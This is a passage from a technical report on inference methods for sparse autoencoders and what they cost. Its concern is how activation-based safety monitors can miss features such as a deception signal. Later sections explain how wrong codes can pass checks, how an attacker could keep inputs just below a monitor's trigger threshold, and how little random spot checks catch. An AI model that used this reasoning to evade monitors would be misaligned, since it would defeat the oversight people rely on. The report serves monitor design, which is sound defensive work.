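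*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) tested the idea on images, using models with several layers, each of which explained the codes of the layer below. It compared four inference methods: ISTA, an accelerated solver, a LISTA-style encoder, and a hybrid that followed the encoder with a few ISTA-style steps. The hybrid did better than the encoder alone and ran much faster than the solvers that took many steps. However, each method trained its own dictionary, so the hybrid's advantage over the encoder may come partly from better atoms. The dictionaries were also not necessarily overcomplete, which makes inference easier than it is in a language model.

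Barin-Pacela and colleagues report in their conference abstract that a range of hybrids recover performance on new combinations of features. In their preprint, however, warm starts gained little with dictionaries that were mostly poor.

The longer a warm-started solver runs, the less its result depends on the encoder's training distribution. With unit-length atoms, the constant L that sets ISTA's step size is at least N/n, the number of atoms divided by the number of dimensions, which is 7.1 here. If the encoder activates a false atom that overlaps with no other active atom, each step removes at most 1/L of that atom's coefficient, apart from the small effect of the penalty. At L = 7.1, about 47% of the false coefficient remains after 5 steps and about 2% after 25. Real dictionaries often have a larger L, which makes the correction slower.

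Five ISTA steps after an encoder pass take about 830 million operations, or 16% of the operations in the forward pass. With stored overlaps and about 100 active atoms, they take about 170 million.

### Encoders refitted on new data

Developers can retrain the encoder on the new kind of input while keeping the dictionary fixed, instead of correcting each code. Pierre-Alexandre Mattei and Jes Frellsen proposed this for variational autoencoders in 2018, and it worked well in Zhang, Hayes and Barber's experiment on MNIST.

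Because the atoms keep their meanings, a monitor's developers would not have to relabel thousands of them. They would still have to check the alarm thresholds, since the new encoder may assign different coefficients. The training needs no labels. For each token, it requires a forward pass, a reconstruction and two multiplications to compute the gradient, about 300 million operations in all. One pass of training therefore takes about a hundredth as much compute as running 200 iterations of FISTA on the same tokens.

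Refitting the encoder replaces one training distribution with another. It suits a lasting change, such as a model's move from general text to medical records, where unlabelled examples accumulate quickly. It doesn't help with the first prompt of a new attack, and it cannot add atoms missing from the dictionary.

### The case against one shared encoder

In *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu blame amortisation for several familiar faults of autoencoders: atoms that never activate, atoms that activate on far too many inputs, feature splitting and feature absorption. They found that greater sparsity usually made several of these faults worse at once, and they attribute this to the compromises that one encoder has to make across all inputs.

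According to an online summary of *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers followed standard and TopK autoencoders through training and measured the faults along with the objective gap. To measure splitting, they recorded how much a probe's F1 rose when it could use two atoms instead of one. In one standard autoencoder late in training, 35% of atoms never activated, the second atom raised F1 by 0.50, and the absorption rate was 0.92. The average objective gap fell during training even as some of the faults grew.

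They then kept the decoder and changed only the inference method. One version refined the encoder's code with a few ISTA steps, and another solved for each code from scratch. The researchers adjusted λ to keep the number of active atoms about the same. The table gives the summary's figures, including those for LocA-SAE, which they propose as a compromise.

| Autoencoder | Inference | Normalised error | Atoms never active | F1 gain from second atom | Absorption rate |
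|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia | Encoder | 1.499 | 31% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| TopK, Pythia | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| LocA-SAE, Pythia | Grouped encoders | 0.427 | None | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma | Encoder | 0.341 | 10% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

More ISTA steps mainly improved reconstruction. For a BatchTopK autoencoder, going from 5 steps to 50 reduced the normalised error from 0.477 to 0.046, but the absorption rate rose slightly, from 0.110 to 0.121.

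These results look better for per-input inference than most others, but there are reasons for caution. A normalised error of 1.499 is worse than that of a constant output, so something was wrong with the Pythia encoder, and almost any change would have improved on it. The drop in absorption from 0.923 to zero on Gemma is hard to reconcile with Chanin's finding that matching pursuit increased absorption on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin trained the dictionary with the solver, while Sun and colleagues added theirs after training, and the two measures of absorption may differ.

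The causal argument also has a gap. If the encoder's distance from the optimum caused the faults, they should have eased as that distance shrank, but some got worse. Sparsity can also produce absorption without any encoder error, as in the "animal" and "dog" example. Swapping the inference method provides better evidence than the trends during training, although Vafaii and colleagues' summary of the paper shows that the swap did not help every autoencoder.

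### How LocA-SAE groups its atoms

LocA-SAE is short for Local Amortized SAE. It avoids solving for each input by dividing the atoms among several encoders. According to the summary, training has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary autoencoder.
2. For each atom, scale every activation on which it is active to length 1, average the results, and subtract the length of the average from 1. This is the atom's angular variance.
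3. Sort the atoms by angular variance into eight groups, and give each group its own encoder, starting from the original weights.
4. Fine-tune with a separate TopK limit for each group and one shared decoder. In one configuration, the limits were 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, so at most 26 atoms could be active.

An atom has an angular variance of 0 if it is active only on activations that point the same way. If those activations were split equally between two perpendicular directions, the value would be about 0.29. Sun and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that an atom mixes several meanings. But an atom with one broad meaning, such as "noun", could equally have a high value because it appears in many contexts.

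On Pythia, LocA-SAE had the lowest absorption and splitting in the table, but its reconstruction error was nearly five times that of the encoder followed by ISTA. On Gemma, it left no atom permanently inactive, but this did not make its codes more informative. Vafaii and colleagues note that it scored below the standard autoencoder on the same probes.

The grouped encoders may also differ less from an ordinary encoder than their name suggests. An ordinary encoder already has a separate row of weights for every atom. If each group's encoder is a single matrix that scores only the atoms in that group, stacking the eight matrices gives an ordinary encoder matrix. The only changes are then the extra training and the separate TopK limits. Every score is still one weighted sum of the activation, so the rank argument against exact recovery still applies. The limits could even make codes worse on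 unfamiliar text, because if an input contains four features from a group that may activate only two, the code has to omit two of them, however strong they are.

### Which options still depend on training inputs

The table compares the options for 16,384 atoms. All of them depend on training data because the dictionary is learned from it, so the last column covers only inference.

| Option | Operations per token | Does inference depend on training inputs? |
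|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 75 million | Yes |
| Grouped encoders (LocA-SAE) | About 75 million | Yes, including the limit for each group |
| Refitted encoder | 75 million | Yes, on the newer inputs |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 306 million | Yes |
| Encoder, then 5 ISTA steps | 830 million | Partly, and less with each step |
| Matching pursuit with stored overlaps | 78 million | No, apart from the choice of L0 |
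| FISTA, 200 iterations | 30 billion | No, apart from the choice of λ |

### Solving only for selected tokens

A monitor could run the encoder on every token and a solver only on suspicious ones. With 200 iterations of FISTA on 1% of tokens, the monitor would average about 380 million operations per token, or 7% of the forward pass. At 10% of tokens, it would average about 3.1 billion, or 59%. This works only if encoder error is rare and the monitor can detect where it occurs. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) notes that the gap between an encoder's coefficients and the optimal ones can be small on familiar data, which gives some support for the first condition.

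The simplest trigger for running a solver is a large residual. Checking for one takes little compute, since rebuilding an activation from 85 atoms requires only about 400,000 operations. But a large residual mostly reflects error that a solver can't remove. Engels and colleagues found that gradient pursuit barely reduced the unexplained variance with a dictionary of this size. Tokens with unusually large residuals might gain more, but many will contain features the dictionary has no atom for.

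A better trigger would test whether the code is close to optimal. For the objective Q with non-negative coefficients, a standard result in convex optimisation bounds the objective gap without solving the problem. Let r be the residual x − Dz, and let m be the largest inner product between r and any atom. Set s = λ/m if m is greater than λ, and s = 1 otherwise. Then

objective gap ≤ Q(z) − ½‖x‖² + ½‖x − sr‖²

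In the first section's example, the ReLU encoder's code (0.1, 0.3, 0.5) leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.1). The largest inner product, m, is 0.2, so s is 0.5 and the bound is 0.021, compared with a true gap of 0.020. Finding m requires one multiplication by Dᵀ, so the test takes as much compute as another encoder pass. The test suits encoders trained with the ℓ₁ penalty. JumpReLU and TopK encoders don't shrink their coefficients, so the bound can be large even when the code is good.

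A monitor could also use disagreement between two methods as a trigger. With stored overlaps, it could run matching pursuit alongside the encoder on every token, then run FISTA on tokens where the two codes differ by more than a threshold. The threshold would have to allow for ordinary differences, such as those *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports between the encoder and orthogonal matching pursuit. Comparing two separately trained encoders would be a weaker check, because both may have learned the same spurious pattern.

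### Wrong codes that look right

Some wrong codes would pass all these tests. In the earlier example, x = (0.6, 0.8) comes from d₁ and d₂ but also lies exactly along d₃. A TopK encoder with k = 1, matching pursuit and FISTA all choose d₃, and the encoder leaves no residual, so nothing looks unusual. A misdirected atom can also produce a wrong code that passes.

A missed feature can also go unnoticed because it is weak. Suppose an encoder misses a feature that signals deception, with a strength equal to 5% of the activation's length. If the feature's atom is perpendicular to the rest of the activation, the omission adds 0.25% of the activation's squared length to the residual. When the residual already holds about 30% of that squared length, nobody would notice the difference.

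A monitor could look for such features by comparing the residual with the atoms for the features it tracks. If the rest of the residual pointed in a random direction, its inner product with any one atom would have a standard deviation of about 1.1% of the activation's length. The missed feature adds 5%, which is more than four standard deviations. Checking 100 atoms takes less than half a million operations, and with a threshold of four standard deviations, about 0.3% of ordinary tokens would trigger the solver. Real residuals have structure, so the false alarm rate would probably be higher, but this test is far more sensitive to a weak feature than a test of the residual's overall size.

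An attacker who knows the trigger can try to keep an input just below its threshold. Checking some tokens at random prevents this but catches little. If deception shows on 20 tokens and the monitor checks one token in a thousand, it has about a 2% chance of checking at least one of the 20. Random checks are more useful for estimating how often the encoder and solver disagree in normal use.

### Linear probes and monitors that produce text

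An alternative to better codes is a linear probe applied directly to the model's activations. On a Gemma-2-2B activation, a probe takes about 4,600 operations, so 16,384 probes take as much computation as one encoder pass. In Smith and colleagues' test on harmful intent, such a probe also beat the probes on sparse codes. Linear probes can fail under a distribution shift too, but they take so little computation that developers can train many of them on varied examples.

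Anthropic has focused more on another approach. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey describes tools that translate a model's internal activity into text and that now underlie some of the company's production monitors. The team does not yet trust them as a main safeguard. If such a tool is a trained network that handles every activation in the same way, it could also do worse on activations unlike those it was trained on.

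Sparse autoencoders remain useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas a dictionary can reveal an unexpected one, as it did with the question marks in the harmful-intent study. Atoms can also be used for interventions, as in the jailbreak defence CC-Delta.

The compute needed for per-input inference hardly matters in this kind of work. Running 200 iterations of FISTA on a suspicious conversation of 10,000 tokens would take about as much compute as running Gemma-2-2B on 58,000 tokens. An investigator could also repeat the calculation with several values of λ to see which atoms stay active.
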